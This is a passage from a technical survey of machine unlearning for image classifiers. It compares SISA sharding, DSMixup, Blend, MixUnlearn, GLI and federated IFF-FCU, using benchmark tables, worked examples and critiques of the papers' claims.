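| Emotion (RAF-DB) | 75.35%, 0.1852 | 68.97%, 0.0195 | 57.88%, 0.0192 | 66.13%, 0.0372 |
| Three attributes (MUCAC) | 92.12%, 0.0501 | 87.00%, 0.0044 | 92.33%, 0.0511 | 91.29%, 0.0281 |
| One attribute (MUCAC) | 90.16%, 0.0461 | 84.93%, 0.0149 | 91.42%, 0.0663 | 89.97%, 0.0306 |

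The paper defines the forgetting score as twice the distance from 0.5, but its combined scores are correct only if the printed forgetting scores were not doubled. The printed scores are therefore on the same scale as GLI's.

DLFD has a higher combined score than UNSIR on all four tasks. With two other networks included, it scores higher in 11 of 12 comparisons, all except emotion recognition on EfficientNet. For age, however, UNSIR is closer to the retrained model. It is within about one point on both accuracy and the attack, while DLFD is 1.2 points away on accuracy and 3.8 on the attack. For emotion, UNSIR matches the retrained model's forgetting score but loses 11 points more accuracy, so DLFD is the better match overall. On MUCAC, UNSIR forgot nothing by this measure, and DLFD forgot only part of what it should have.

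UNSIR's forgetting score for age on MUFAC with ResNet18 was 0.1990 in the 2024 GLI paper and is 0.0887 here, at about the same accuracy. Its failure to forget in the GLI paper was therefore not inherent to the adapted method. The starting model was different, and the settings may have been too.

DLFD had one advantage over the other methods because its stopping rule uses the forgetting score, which is based on the same kind of attack later used to evaluate it. On the age task, the combined score was 0.7021 with the batch-level push alone, 0.7536 after adding the classification loss and 0.7698 after adding the stopping rule.

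GLI is missing from these tables but can be compared indirectly on the single MUCAC attribute, because most of the baseline results match those in the GLI supplement almost exactly. The supplement labels the attribute as young or old, and the DLFD paper labels it as gender. Young or old is probably correct, since the 2023 benchmark paper reports about 91% accuracy for that attribute and 98% for gender. GLI reached 90.65% accuracy and a forgetting score of 0.0355, while DLFD reached 89.97% and 0.0306. Their combined scores, 0.9177 and 0.9192, are practically the same.

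On MUFAC, DLFD's combined score of 0.7698 is higher than GLI's 0.7538. But DLFD started from a model with 3.8 points more accuracy, which adds 0.019 to the combined score, more than the 0.016 difference between the methods. Choi and Na didn't run DLFD with random pairs in place of the matching, so it's unclear whether comparing whole batches improves on GLI.

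## DSMixup: mixing data shards to retrain faster

DSMixup retrains on data without the deleted images and uses mixup to shorten the retraining, whereas UNSIR and GLI edit a trained model. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022) introduced DSMixup in *Dynamically Selected Mixup Machine Unlearning*. The method builds on SISA (Sharded, Isolated, Sliced and Aggregated training).

### How SISA limits retraining

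In an ordinary network, any image can influence any parameter, so a deletion affects the whole network. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, confine the influence of each image to one of several smaller training runs:

1. Split the training set at random into S shards, with each image in exactly one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, with no exchange of information between the models.
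3. To classify a new image, run it through all S models and take a majority vote.
4. When someone withdraws an image, delete it from its shard and retrain only that shard's model.

With 20 shards, a single deletion means retraining on a twentieth of the data.

Slicing saves some more time. The company divides each shard into R slices and trains the model on the first slice, then on the first two, and so on, saving a copy of the parameters before it adds each new slice. If a deleted image was in slice 30, training can restart from the copy trained only on slices 1 to 29. The average saving is limited because the later stages use more data and take most of the time. Retraining after one deletion takes, on average, 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the time needed to retrain the whole shard, so the speed-up is at most 1.5.

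The voting rule shouldn't depend on the training data. Bourtoule and colleagues considered a controller network that learns which model to trust for each image, but it improved accuracy only modestly. The company would also have to retrain the controller whenever someone withdrew an image used to train it.

Sharding saves less when there are many requests to process at once, because they affect more shards. If a company handles K random deletions as one batch, the expected number of images it has to retrain on is

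N(1 − (1 − 1/S)^K) − K

where N is the size of the training set and (1 − 1/S)^K is the chance that a given shard escapes all K deletions. With 20 shards, 8 deletions mean retraining on about 34% of the data, and 60 deletions mean retraining on about 95%. This fits the finding by Bourtoule and colleagues that SISA is faster than full retraining only while there are fewer than three times as many requests as shards. At that point, only about 5% of the shards are still untouched.

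### The accuracy cost of small shards

Each model in the ensemble learns from only a fraction of the data, and voting doesn't always recover the lost accuracy. The loss can be small on simple tasks. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, Bourtoule and colleagues processed 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. With more than 20 shards, the loss grew to over five points even on simple tasks like these.

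Sharding reduces accuracy more on harder tasks. On ImageNet, full retraining gave 76.15% accuracy, and SISA was 18.76 points lower on average. Averaging the models' probabilities instead of counting votes recovered only 1.68 of those points. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so splitting it leaves each model with few images per class. Starting from a pretrained network greatly reduces the accuracy loss. When Bourtoule and colleagues adapted an ImageNet model to CIFAR-100 with ten shards, accuracy fell by about four points.

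*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) attributes the loss to training the models independently, which discards what a model could have learned from images in different shards together. It also points out that each prediction requires more computation as the number of shards grows, since every image has to go through every model.

Peng and colleagues tested SISA in 2025 against a single network retrained on all the retained data. These are the accuracies on test images, excluding any removed classes:

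| Dataset and data removed | Retrained | SISA |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one class | 98.79% | 99.11% |
| SVHN, one class | 94.20% | 92.04% |
| SVHN, individual images | 93.44% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10, one class | 86.80% | 73.01% |
| CIFAR-10, individual images | 86.99% | 54.49% |
| ImageNet (Vision Transformer), 100 classes | 78.17% | 70.50% |
| ImageNet (Vision Transformer), individual images | 72.58% | 68.14% |

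On SVHN and CIFAR-10, removing individual images meant deleting 40% of the images in five of the ten classes, far more than the handful of deletions SISA was designed for. The Vision Transformer was pretrained, which may be why it lost less accuracy than the CIFAR-10 network on a harder dataset. The description of the SISA baseline omits the number of shards, so it's unclear how much a different split would have helped.

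Random sharding is also a poor fit for class-level unlearning, because every shard contains examples of the class to be removed. Mahi, Ferdous and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures*, put each CIFAR-10 class in only one of two shards, so that removing a class affects only one model. They also included a sample of the earlier slices when training on each new slice, because the model otherwise forgot the classes it had learned first. Increasing the sample from 20% to 40% raised accuracy from 69.7% to 73.9% before unlearning and from 67.8% to 71.1% afterwards, but increased training time from 52.7 to 58.2 seconds.

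This arrangement makes it harder to combine the models, because each is trained on only five of the ten classes. A majority vote makes little sense, so the ensemble uses the most confident answer instead. But a model trained without cats may still label a cat as a dog with high confidence. Mahi and colleagues later added a network that chooses a model for each image, but this network is a kind of controller and would need retraining if it had been trained on the deleted class.

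### How DSMixup reduces the retraining

DSMixup starts with the shards that SISA would have to retrain on. According to Peng and colleagues, it mixes them into a smaller set and retrains on that. When they compared it with their own method, they mixed two shards at a time.

Peng and colleagues don't explain what "dynamically selected" refers to in the original paper's title, how DSMixup chooses the mixing weights, or whether it averages the labels of the blended images, as mixup usually does. They also don't repeat any of that paper's results, so their own tests are the evidence for how well DSMixup works.

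Suppose the animal shelter splits its 50,000 photos at random into ten shards of 5,000, and four owners then withdraw one photo each. About half the time, the four photos will all be in different shards, and SISA will have to retrain four models on 4,999 photos each. If DSMixup mixes those four shards in pairs, with each photo going into exactly one blend, only two models need retraining.

| Procedure | Models to retrain | Images per epoch |
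|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 1 | 49,996 |
| SISA | 4 | 19,996 |
| DSMixup, mixing in pairs | 2 | 9,998 |

Mixing shards again halves the number of training images per epoch, from about 20,000 to about 10,000. The new ensemble has eight models instead of ten, of which six are unchanged and two are trained on mixed shards.

Later deletions are more likely to affect a mixed shard than an ordinary one, because a deletion from either of its source shards affects it. If the next photo withdrawn is equally likely to come from any of the original shards, it has a 10% chance of affecting a given ordinary shard and a 20% chance of affecting a given mixed one. After five such deletions, an ordinary shard has a 59% chance of being untouched and a mixed shard has a 33% chance.

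The next retraining takes no longer, since a mixed shard still contains only about 5,000 blends, but one withdrawn photo now invalidates a model that learned from almost 10,000 photos. If the company then combined the two mixed shards, the resulting model would depend on about 20,000 photos, any of which could force another retraining. After enough rounds of mixing, the ensemble would consist of a few models trained on heavily blended images and would lose most of the isolation that made SISA efficient.

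### Which requests DSMixup can handle

DSMixup can handle both class-level and data-level requests because it needs no special forgetting step. The company removes the withdrawn images, whether or not they share a class, and retrains on the rest.

Both kinds of request can require retraining every model, however. If the shelter removes all 5,000 cats, every shard loses about 500 photos, so SISA has to retrain all ten models on a total of 45,000 photos, as many as full retraining would use. Removing 100 random cat photos also means retraining all ten models if every shard contains at least one of them, which is almost certain. In both cases sharding saves SISA no retraining, while mixing in pairs still halves the number of training images. But every model in the ensemble is then trained on blended images.

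DSMixup only works on models trained in shards. A single network trained on all 50,000 photos has no part known to be free of the withdrawn ones, so the company would have to train a sharded ensemble from scratch, and doing that without the withdrawn photos would already complete the unlearning. To benefit from DSMixup, the company therefore has to accept SISA's lower accuracy before the first deletion request arrives, whereas it can apply UNSIR or GLI to an ordinary trained model.

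### Whether the unlearning is exact

Peng and colleagues classify DSMixup as exact unlearning. Whether this is right depends on details that their description leaves out.

The company has to remove the withdrawn images before it mixes any data. A blend of 30% withdrawn cat photo and 70% retained dog photo still contains the cat's pixels at reduced strength, so a model trained on the blend has been trained on the withdrawn photo.

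The choice of which photos to mix can also carry information from the withdrawn photos into the new models. Suppose the company uses the old models to score all the retained photos and blends those with the lowest confidence scores. The old models trained on the withdrawn photos, so those photos would influence which blends the new models learn from. Choosing at random would avoid this, as would scoring with a model that never trained on the withdrawn photos. For the same reason, the new models have to start from random parameters or from a copy saved before the withdrawn photos entered training.

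If DSMixup meets these conditions, none of its models has trained on the forget set, directly or indirectly. Bourtoule and colleagues define unlearning more strictly, requiring that training on an image and then unlearning it produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. If DSMixup mixes shards only in response to deletions, it does not meet this definition. In the shelter example, training from scratch without the four photos produces ten ordinary models, while DSMixup produces six ordinary models and two trained on blends. Someone who knew the ensemble's structure could tell that photos had been deleted and from which shards, but not what the photos showed.

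*Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves that even in plain SISA, some algorithms can fail a strict formal definition of unlearning when people choose their deletions after seeing the published models. The proof uses an extreme case in which each "model" is a lookup table of the data in its shard. Everyone can then see who is in the first shard, and those people could all ask for deletion, which would leave that shard empty and the others full. A fresh random assignment of the remaining data would almost never produce this split. Real networks reveal much less about their shards, so the result limits what anyone can prove in general, but doesn't show that ordinary uses of SISA leak information.

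Exact unlearning also doesn't guarantee results like those of a single retrained network. When Peng and colleagues removed individual CIFAR-10 images, SISA correctly classified 53.45% of the removed images, compared with 77.85% for the retrained network. SISA scored lower because the ensemble was weak in general, not because it had forgotten too much. Its accuracy on the test images was similar, at 54.49%. A fairer reference for checking exactness would be a second SISA ensemble trained from the start without the removed images.

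### Why blending may reduce accuracy

Replacing two photos with one blend discards information. If λ is 0.7 and a blended pixel has the value 170, the original values could have been 200 and 100, 170 and 170, or many other pairs. The model also has to classify unblended photos after training only on blends, and most random pairs in the shelter's data would show two different kinds of animal.

Ordinary mixup has less of this problem because it can pair each photo with a new partner in every epoch, whereas DSMixup reuses the same blends if it creates its mixed shards only once. Ordinary mixup also often draws a λ close to 0 or 1, which leaves one of the two photos almost intact.

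*GeMix* (2025), a paper on augmenting medical images, compared adding mixup images to real ones with replacing the real ones entirely. A classifier scored about 0.89 when trained on real images, about 0.90 on real and mixup images together, and only about 0.60 on mixup images alone. The task is different and the blends may not resemble DSMixup's, but the result is a reason to expect some loss in performance.

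Peng and colleagues write that DSMixup sometimes gives up accuracy for efficiency. Their CIFAR-10 results don't show a consistent loss relative to SISA. DSMixup was about nine points less accurate after a class was removed, but about nine points more accurate after individual images were removed. A useful control would merge each pair of shards and train on a random half of the photos without blending them. This would take the same time per epoch as DSMixup, so mixing is only worthwhile if a model learns more from 5,000 blends than from 5,000 real photos.

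### Blend: merging similar images

Blending similar images should lose less information than blending dissimilar ones. *Leveraging Distribution Matching to Make Approximate Machine Unlearning Faster* (Khan, 2025) uses this idea in a method called Blend. It shortens approximate unlearning, where repeated passes through the retain set take most of the time.

Blend prepares a smaller retain set in four steps:

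1. Pass the training images through a small network with random parameters to get a list of features for each image.
2. Within each class, group images with similar features into clusters, using the standard k-means algorithm.
3. Replace each cluster that contains no forgotten images with a single blend.
4. In the other clusters, delete the forgotten images and keep the retained ones unaltered.

(The published algorithm has the two kinds of cluster the wrong way round, but the accompanying text is clear.)

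The blend of a cluster is a weighted average of all its images:

B = Σ wⱼ xⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Blend learns the weights wⱼ so that the features of B are as close as possible to the average features of the images xⱼ. It does this across many random feature networks, so the result doesn't depend too much on any one of them. All the images in a cluster belong to the same class, so the blend can keep their label.

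Retained images near the forgotten ones are left unblended, which is meant to preserve detail where it matters most for unlearning. Blending them could produce images close to the forgotten ones in feature space and work against the forgetting.

Blend is fast because it learns only one weight per image. Other dataset condensation methods adjust every pixel of the synthetic images. For CIFAR-10 with ten synthetic images per class, they learn 307,200 numbers, while Blend learns 50,000. In Khan's test with a small convolutional network, Blend took 8 to 18 seconds, while three earlier methods took roughly 75 to 300 minutes. Across the experiments, Blend made the retain set 44% smaller on average, and the preparation added about 7.5% to the time of ordinary unlearning.

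Scattered deletions reduce the saving, much as they do for SISA. If each cluster had ten images and the company deleted a random 10% of the data, only about 35% of the clusters would contain no forgotten image. Blend would have to leave the retained images in the other clusters unchanged.

Khan also changed the loss function so that unlearning needs fewer epochs, and this accounts for most of the total speed-up. For a single round of unlearning, the new loss alone reduced the running time by 76.82%, and the new loss with Blend reduced it by 84.61%. If these averages cover the same tests, Blend removed about a third of the remaining time. Over several rounds, the reductions were 51.83% and 54.45%, so Blend removed only about 5% of the remaining time.

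Unlike DSMixup, Blend works with a model that was never trained in shards, because it only prepares data for methods that edit an existing model. The forgotten images have already influenced that model's parameters, so the result is approximate even though no blend contains a forgotten image. The forgotten images also affect the clusters, because Blend groups the whole training set before separating them out. This matters little for approximate unlearning, but clustering in the same order in DSMixup would undermine its claim to be exact.

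## MixUnlearn: mixing forgotten images with retained ones

MixUnlearn (Peng et al., ICLR 2025) blends each forgotten image with a retained one and uses the blends to edit a trained model, whereas DSMixup blends retained data to shorten retraining. MixUnlearn's main purpose is to prevent catastrophic unlearning. It can remove whole classes or individual images, and it needs both the forget set and the retain set.

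### Why forgetting spreads to similar images

Many approximate methods train the model on retained images while making it forget others, but it can still get worse at the retained classes. Peng and colleagues argue that this training preserves accuracy on the retained images themselves, but not on unseen images that lie between the retained and forgotten ones in the network's feature space.

Suppose the animal shelter's classifier has to forget cats and keep dogs. Training reinforces its ability to recognize the dogs in the retain set. But a new photo of a small dog with pointed ears may have features closer to a cat's than to those of most training dogs. Forgetting cats then strongly affects the classifier's prediction for this photo, and training on the other dogs does little to preserve it.

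Peng and colleagues use CIFAR-10 to show what happens to birds when a model forgets airplanes. They plotted the network's features after running MixUnlearn without the loss it computes on blended images, and the bird images formed a more scattered and less distinct cluster. They saw a similar effect with LAF, an earlier method that unlearns without labels. The full version of MixUnlearn produced a plot much more like the retrained model's. The plots fit the explanation, but the paper doesn't report accuracy on birds, so it's unclear how many birds the model misclassified.

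*Cross-Domain Generalization in Machine Unlearning via Label-Conditioned Energy Magnitude Regularization* (2026) also measured this kind of damage. Accuracy on lions fell by 75% when a model forgot tigers, and accuracy on pliers fell by 46% when it forgot scissors. After the model forgot tigers, the median drop in accuracy was 28% for the more similar classes and 11% for the rest. Most of the correlation between similarity and damage came from the nearest class.

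Average accuracy can hide such losses. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) reports that many methods keep high overall accuracy on the retained classes but lose more on the 2%, 5% or 10% of retained images closest to the forgotten class. After deleting half the images of a class, Dolgova and Stich found similar local damage that aggregate measures missed.

Repairing the damage can also bring back what the model forgot. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) made a model forget a set of images, then tried to restore its accuracy on similar retained images while holding the average loss on the forget set steady. Accuracy on the forget set still rose. The model recovered the forgotten images that most resembled the retained ones, while higher loss on the others kept the average steady.

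### How the generator makes blends

Ordinary mixup blends images in the same proportions at every pixel. Peng and colleagues expected a model to handle such regular blends too easily, so they trained a small generator network to make harder ones. The generator has 66,000 parameters, compared with 11.3 million in the ResNet-18 it helps to edit.

The generator computes a mask M from the original model's features for the two images and a mixing ratio λ. The blend is

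x_mix = M ⊙ x_f + (1 − M) ⊙ x_r

where x_f is the forgotten image, x_r the retained one, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. For example, take the three cat pixels (200, 40, 90) and the three dog pixels (100, 140, 90) from the earlier mixup example. A mask of (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) gives (190, 130, 90), so the first pixel comes mostly from the cat and the second mostly from the dog.

The generator learns to blend images so that the current model still predicts the forgotten image's class and not the retained image's. The model then trains to do the opposite. In one published example, a blend of an airplane and a frog with λ = 0.5 looks mostly like an airplane, and the frog is hard to make out.

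### The two losses

Both losses measure the difference between a prediction and a target by cosine similarity:

S(a, b) = 1 − cos(a, b)

Here a is the list of class probabilities the model predicts, and b is the target, usually a list with 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. S is 0 when the model gives all the probability to the labelled class and 1 when it gives that class none.

The loss on blended images is

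L_mix = Σ_r log [ exp((1 − λ) · S(u(x_mix), p_r)) / Σ_f exp(λ · S(u(x_mix), p_f) / τ_mix) ]

The outer sum runs over the retained images in a batch and the inner sum over the forgotten ones. The function u is the model being edited, p_r and p_f are the targets for the retained and forgotten images, and λ is the forgotten image's nominal share of the blend. The temperature τ_mix controls the strength of the forgetting term. Lowering this loss moves the model's prediction for a blend towards the retained image's label and away from the forgotten image's label.

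With only one image of each kind, the logarithm and exponentials cancel:

L_mix = (1 − λ) · S_r − λ · S_f / τ_mix

where S_r and S_f are the differences from the two targets. Suppose λ is 0.5, τ_mix is 1, and the model rates a cat-dog blend as 60% cat and 40% dog. Then S_r is 0.45, S_f is 0.17 and the loss is 0.14. If training changes the answer to 10% cat and 90% dog, the loss falls to −0.44. The generator minimises −L_mix, with a temperature of its own, so it would prefer the first answer.

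A second loss does the same for the original, unblended images:

L_real = Σ_r log [ exp(S(u(x_r), p_r)) / Σ_f exp(S(u(x_f), p_f) / τ_real) ]

It makes the model more accurate on retained images and less accurate on forgotten ones. Training minimises L_mix + ω · L_real, where ω is the weight of L_real.

Because S can't exceed 1, the model can't keep lowering these losses without limit, as it could with gradient ascent on cross-entropy. Peng and colleagues say this bound reduces the risk of large, damaging gradients. The temperature also limits forgetting. In L_real, when a batch has equal numbers of retained and forgotten images, the forgetting term pulls on each image 1/τ_real as strongly as the retention term, on average. Peng and colleagues tried values of τ_real from 2 to 40, so the forgetting term was between 1/2 and 1/40 as strong as the retention term.

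Neither loss uses any information about the retrained model. This matters little for class-level unlearning, but when unlearning individual images, L_real pushes the model towards wrong answers that a retrained model mostly wouldn't give. The result therefore depends on the settings and on when training stops. Peng and colleagues used a fixed budget of 40 epochs for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and they describe when to stop as an open question.

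Using L_mix also assumes that a retrained model would classify an airplane-frog blend as a frog. That is plausible, but a model that had never seen an airplane might classify the blend as a bird instead. Comparing the unlearned and retrained models' predictions on blends would test the assumption.

### Missing and wrong labels

MixUnlearn can also run without labels. It then uses the original model's predictions as targets, after sharpening them to make the most likely class stand out:

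p_i = q_i^(1/T) / Σ_j q_j^(1/T)

Here q_i is the original model's probability for class i, and T is a temperature that Peng and colleagues set to 0.3. If the original model assigns 60% to cat, 30% to dog and 10% to horse, the sharpened target is about 91%, 9% and 0.2%.

Leaving out the labels made little difference in the class-level tests. After removing one CIFAR-10 class, MixUnlearn had 87.10% accuracy on the other classes with labels and 86.32% without, compared with 86.80% for the retrained model. The original model had trained on labelled data in both cases, so only the unlearning was done without labels. In a separate CIFAR-10 test, 60% of the training data had no labels from the start. There, MixUnlearn reached 77.65% test accuracy after removing individual images, about three points below retraining.

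Peng and colleagues also tested whether MixUnlearn could remove the effect of bad labels. They gave 60% of the images in five CIFAR-10 classes wrong labels, then used MixUnlearn to make the model forget those images. Afterwards, the model predicted the assigned wrong label for 4.87% of them, compared with 3.42% for the retrained model, and its test accuracy was 82.13%, compared with 84.69%. The losses suit this task well because they push the model away from the wrong labels, as retraining without those labels would.

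### What each part contributes

To find out which parts of the method matter, Peng and colleagues removed them one at a time. These are the results of the label-free version for removing one CIFAR-10 class:

| Version | Accuracy on retained classes | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 86.80% | 67.98% |
| Full MixUnlearn | 86.32% | 68.48% |
| Plain mixup instead of the generator (α = 0.75) | 85.42% | 65.15% |
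| No sharpening | 85.83% | 70.27% |
| No loss on blended images | 82.15% | 61.30% |
| No loss on real images | 29.30% | 58.42% |

All versions had zero accuracy on the forgotten class. The attack is a membership inference attack, and a result closer to the retrained model's is better.

Adding plain mixup raises accuracy by 3.3 points, and the learned generator adds another 0.9, so nearly four-fifths of the improvement comes from plain mixup. On Fashion-MNIST, plain mixup similarly provides 3.7 of the 4.2 points gained. On MNIST, plain mixup does slightly better than the generator, at 99.25% against 98.88%.

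The exact mixing ratios also seem to matter little. The parameter α sets the shape of the Beta distribution from which λ is drawn. When α is 0.35, about 26% of blends contain between a quarter and three-quarters of each image, compared with 43% at 0.75 and 61% at 1.5. Plain mixup's accuracy was between 84.96% and 85.42% at all three values.

The choice of target for the blends may matter more. Peng and colleagues also added plain mixup to LAF, with random labels for the forgotten image's share of each blend. This raised accuracy on the retained classes only from 82.01% to 82.34% on CIFAR-10, but from 84.89% to 88.74% on SVHN.

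Without the loss on real images, the model nearly collapsed, so the blends can't replace ordinary training on retained images. It's also unclear whether the blends need to contain forgotten images. Mixup is a general way to make classifiers less sensitive to small differences, so blends of two retained images might provide some of the same benefit, but Peng and colleagues did not include them as a control.

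For individual images, by contrast, mixing made the forgetting more accurate but did little to protect the model's general performance, which is the problem it was meant to solve. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten images was 80.57% without the loss on blends and 78.48% with it, compared with 77.85% for the retrained model. Test accuracy was 84.62% without the loss and 84.82% with it, a difference well within the variation between runs.

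### Time cost

In timing tests for removing a class, MixUnlearn was faster than retraining and three other approximate methods, including LAF. The generator adds little time because it is small and trains only once every four iterations.

Both procedures ran for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10, so the saving over retraining must come from shorter epochs. Peng and colleagues explain that approximate methods loop only over pairs of forgotten and retained images. If an epoch is one pass through the forget set, removing a CIFAR-10 class uses 15,000 images per epoch (5,000 forgotten, 5,000 retained and 5,000 blended), compared with 45,000 for retraining. The saving would shrink as the forget set grew. In the data-level test, which removed 10,000 images, each epoch would use 30,000 images, compared with 40,000 for retraining.

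The comparison also favours MixUnlearn because the original model had trained for only 20 epochs, and retraining for that many would have taken about half as long.

### A Vision Transformer on ImageNet

For a harder test, Peng and colleagues used a Vision Transformer already trained on ImageNet-21K, a very large image collection. They fine-tuned it on 40,000 photos from the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, or only about 40 per class, and kept another 10,000 for testing.

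| Data removed | Measure | Retrained | MixUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | Accuracy on retained classes | 78.17% | 76.91% |
| 100 classes | Accuracy on forgotten classes | 0% | 1.51% |
| 80% of the photos in 500 classes | Test accuracy | 72.58% | 74.23% |
| 80% of the photos in 500 classes | Accuracy on forgotten photos | 58.63% | 68.27% |

MixUnlearn removed the 100 classes almost completely. It did less well at removing individual photos, on which its accuracy was almost ten points too high. Its slightly higher test accuracy may be another sign that it kept some of what it had learned from them.

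The "retrained" model in this test started from the same pretrained network, so it had already had some exposure to these kinds of object. The test therefore measures how well MixUnlearn undoes the fine-tuning, not whether it would remove knowledge from pretraining.

### Mixing in federated unlearning

In federated learning, several clients, such as hospitals, train a shared model without exchanging their data. A client that leaves may want the model to forget its contribution. Shen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Image Feature Fusion-based Federated Client Unlearning (FCU)*, adapted forget-retain mixup to this problem. Their method, IFF-FCU, adds mixup to an earlier method called FCU:

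1. The departing client blends each of its images with a retained image from another client, using plain mixup.
2. It trains the shared model so that its features for the blends move away from those of the original model and towards those of a weaker model that has never seen the client's data.
3. Every ten steps, it restores slow-varying patterns in the original model's parameters, which are meant to hold general knowledge.
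4. The remaining clients fine-tune the result on their own data for ten rounds.

The description of step 2 is inconsistent. The published loss pulls every blend towards the weaker model. According to the accompanying text, this should happen only when the forgotten image makes up more than half of the blend, and other blends should stay close to the original model. The version in the text makes more sense as a way to protect retained knowledge.

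Shen and colleagues tested IFF-FCU with five clients on brain scans (RSNA-ICH) and photos of skin lesions (ISIC2018). The forget error is the share of the departing client's images that the model gets wrong.

| Model | Brain scans: test accuracy | Forget error | Time | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Forget error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.84% | 6.59% | 3,612 s | 79.98% | 29.95% | 2,469 s |
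| Retrained | 85.52% | 12.28% | 2,873 s | 81.52% | 35.37% | 2,038 s |
| FCU | 86.40% | 11.37% | 177 s | 81.67% | 34.45% | 156 s |
| IFF-FCU | 85.26% | 12.40% | 245 s | 79.03% | 38.23% | 120 s |

Mixing reduced the gap to the retrained model's forget error from 0.9 points to 0.1 on the brain scans, but increased it from 0.9 points to 2.9 on the skin lesions. In this test, adding mixup also worsened the loss of retained knowledge. Test accuracy was lower than with FCU on both datasets, and the error on skin lesions from the remaining clients was 11.62%, compared with 9.66% before unlearning and 5.40% for the retrained model.

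The close match on brain scans also depended on tuning, since Shen and colleagues chose α = 0.2 partly because of that match. At α = 2, the forget error on brain scans fell to 9.9%, well below the retrained model's, while the result for skin lesions improved. At the chosen setting, most training images are nearly unblended, because the method mixes only half the time and only about a sixth of the blends contain more than a quarter of each image.

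The departing client also needs images from other clients, which federated learning is supposed to keep private. Shen and colleagues suggest that the client could instead use similar retained images from its own data, but they did not test this. It also wouldn't work for a client that withdraws all its data, because it would have no retained images to mix.

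## GLI and DSMixup compared with full retraining

In 2025, Peng and colleagues tested MixUnlearn against GLI, DSMixup and SISA on the same data and compared all four methods with full retraining. They described UNSIR but didn't run it, so their results don't show how it ranks against GLI and DSMixup. UNSIR's scores from other studies aren't comparable because they come from differently trained networks.

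### The two deletion tests

The tests follow *Label-Agnostic Forgetting* (2024), which introduced LAF. The class-level test removes every image of class 0, which is airplanes in CIFAR-10, T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST, and the digit zero in MNIST and SVHN. The data-level test removes a random 40% of the training images in classes 5 to 9.

Peng and colleagues used a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and a small network with two convolutional layers for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They repeated each experiment five times with different random seeds and reported the averages.

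Retraining ran for twice as many epochs as the original training (40 versus 20 for the ResNets, 20 versus 10 for the small networks). GLI and MixUnlearn start from the original model, so its shorter training may be part of the reason for any lower accuracy than the retrained models. The results tables also leave out the original model, which makes it hard to tell how much GLI changed it.

### Removing a class

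These are accuracies on test images:

| Dataset | Test images | Retrained | SISA | DSMixup | GLI | MixUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Retained classes | 86.80% | 73.01% | 64.31% | 84.82% | 87.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | Removed class | 0% | 0% | 0% | 47.28% | 0% |
| SVHN | Retained classes | 94.20% | 92.04% | 82.31% | 93.44% | 93.95% |
| SVHN | Removed class | 0% | 0% | 0% | 63.22% | 0% |
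| MNIST | Retained classes | 98.79% | 99.11% | 99.09% | 98.99% | 98.85% |
| MNIST | Removed class | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.51% | 0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Retained classes | 92.71% | 92.33% | 91.56% | 90.87% | 92.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Removed class | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.42% | 0% |

GLI kept its accuracy on the retained classes within two percentage points of retraining but failed to erase the class it was meant to forget. On MNIST, it still recognised almost every zero. Gradient ascent combined with training on retained images also failed there, leaving 81.89% accuracy on the zeros, as did three other approximate methods, which left between 83% and 96%. But on CIFAR-10, GLI was the only one of the nine baselines with access to labels that left more than 6% accuracy on the class to be forgotten.

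The failure follows from GLI's training step, which uses only retained images with their correct labels. For one training image, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the score of any wrong class c is

∂ℓ/∂s_c = p_c

where s_c is the score and p_c the probability that the model gives to that class. A training step therefore lowers the score of a wrong class only as far as the model already considers that class possible. Suppose the animal shelter removes cats and trains on a dog photo that the model rates as 1% cat. The push against "cat" has a strength of 0.01. If the shelter instead trained on a cat photo labelled "dog", and the model rated it as 95% cat, the push would be 95 times stronger. GLI never trains on such an example.

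GLI's perturbation probably weakens this push against "cat" further. Suppose a forgotten cat photo has scores of 4 for cat and 0 for dog, and a retained dog photo has scores of 1 for cat and 3 for dog. The model gives the dog photo an 11.9% probability of being a cat. Moving the dog photo's scores two units directly away from the cat photo's changes them to about −0.41 and 4.41, which lowers that probability to 0.8%. The class-loss guidance also moves the scores in this direction. So the model trains on dogs that are less like cats than the originals, and in this example the push against "cat" is about 15 times weaker than with the unaltered photo.

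By this reasoning, GLI could be worse at removing a class than plain fine-tuning on the retained images. Peng and colleagues didn't use fine-tuning as a baseline, so this can't be confirmed from their results. In the tests of GFOES, fine-tuning alone reduced accuracy on a removed CIFAR-10 class to 11.30%, far below GLI's 47.28%, but the training settings differed.

The differences between datasets fit the explanation fairly well. A network that classifies almost all its training images correctly assigns little probability to wrong classes, so it should forget least. In the data-level test, the retrained models classified 99.50% of the retained training images correctly on MNIST, 96.34% on Fashion-MNIST, 84.15% on CIFAR-10 and 83.70% on SVHN. GLI's accuracy on the removed class was also highest on MNIST, then Fashion-MNIST, and lower on the other two. The amount of forgetting on those two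 varied a lot between runs, with standard deviations of 5.70 and 7.77 points, as one would expect if the forgetting is a side effect that GLI doesn't control.

None of this means that GLI failed at its intended job, since Choi and colleagues explicitly set class removal aside.

### Removing 40% of the images in five classes

The data-level test is closer to what GLI was built for, although it removes far more images than a typical deletion request would.

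| Dataset | Images | Retrained | SISA | DSMixup | GLI | MixUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Test | 86.99% | 54.49% | 63.44% | 84.34% | 85.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | Forgotten | 77.85% | 53.45% | 53.97% | 83.26% | 76.97% |
| SVHN | Test | 93.44% | 82.98% | 81.48% | 93.10% | 93.31% |
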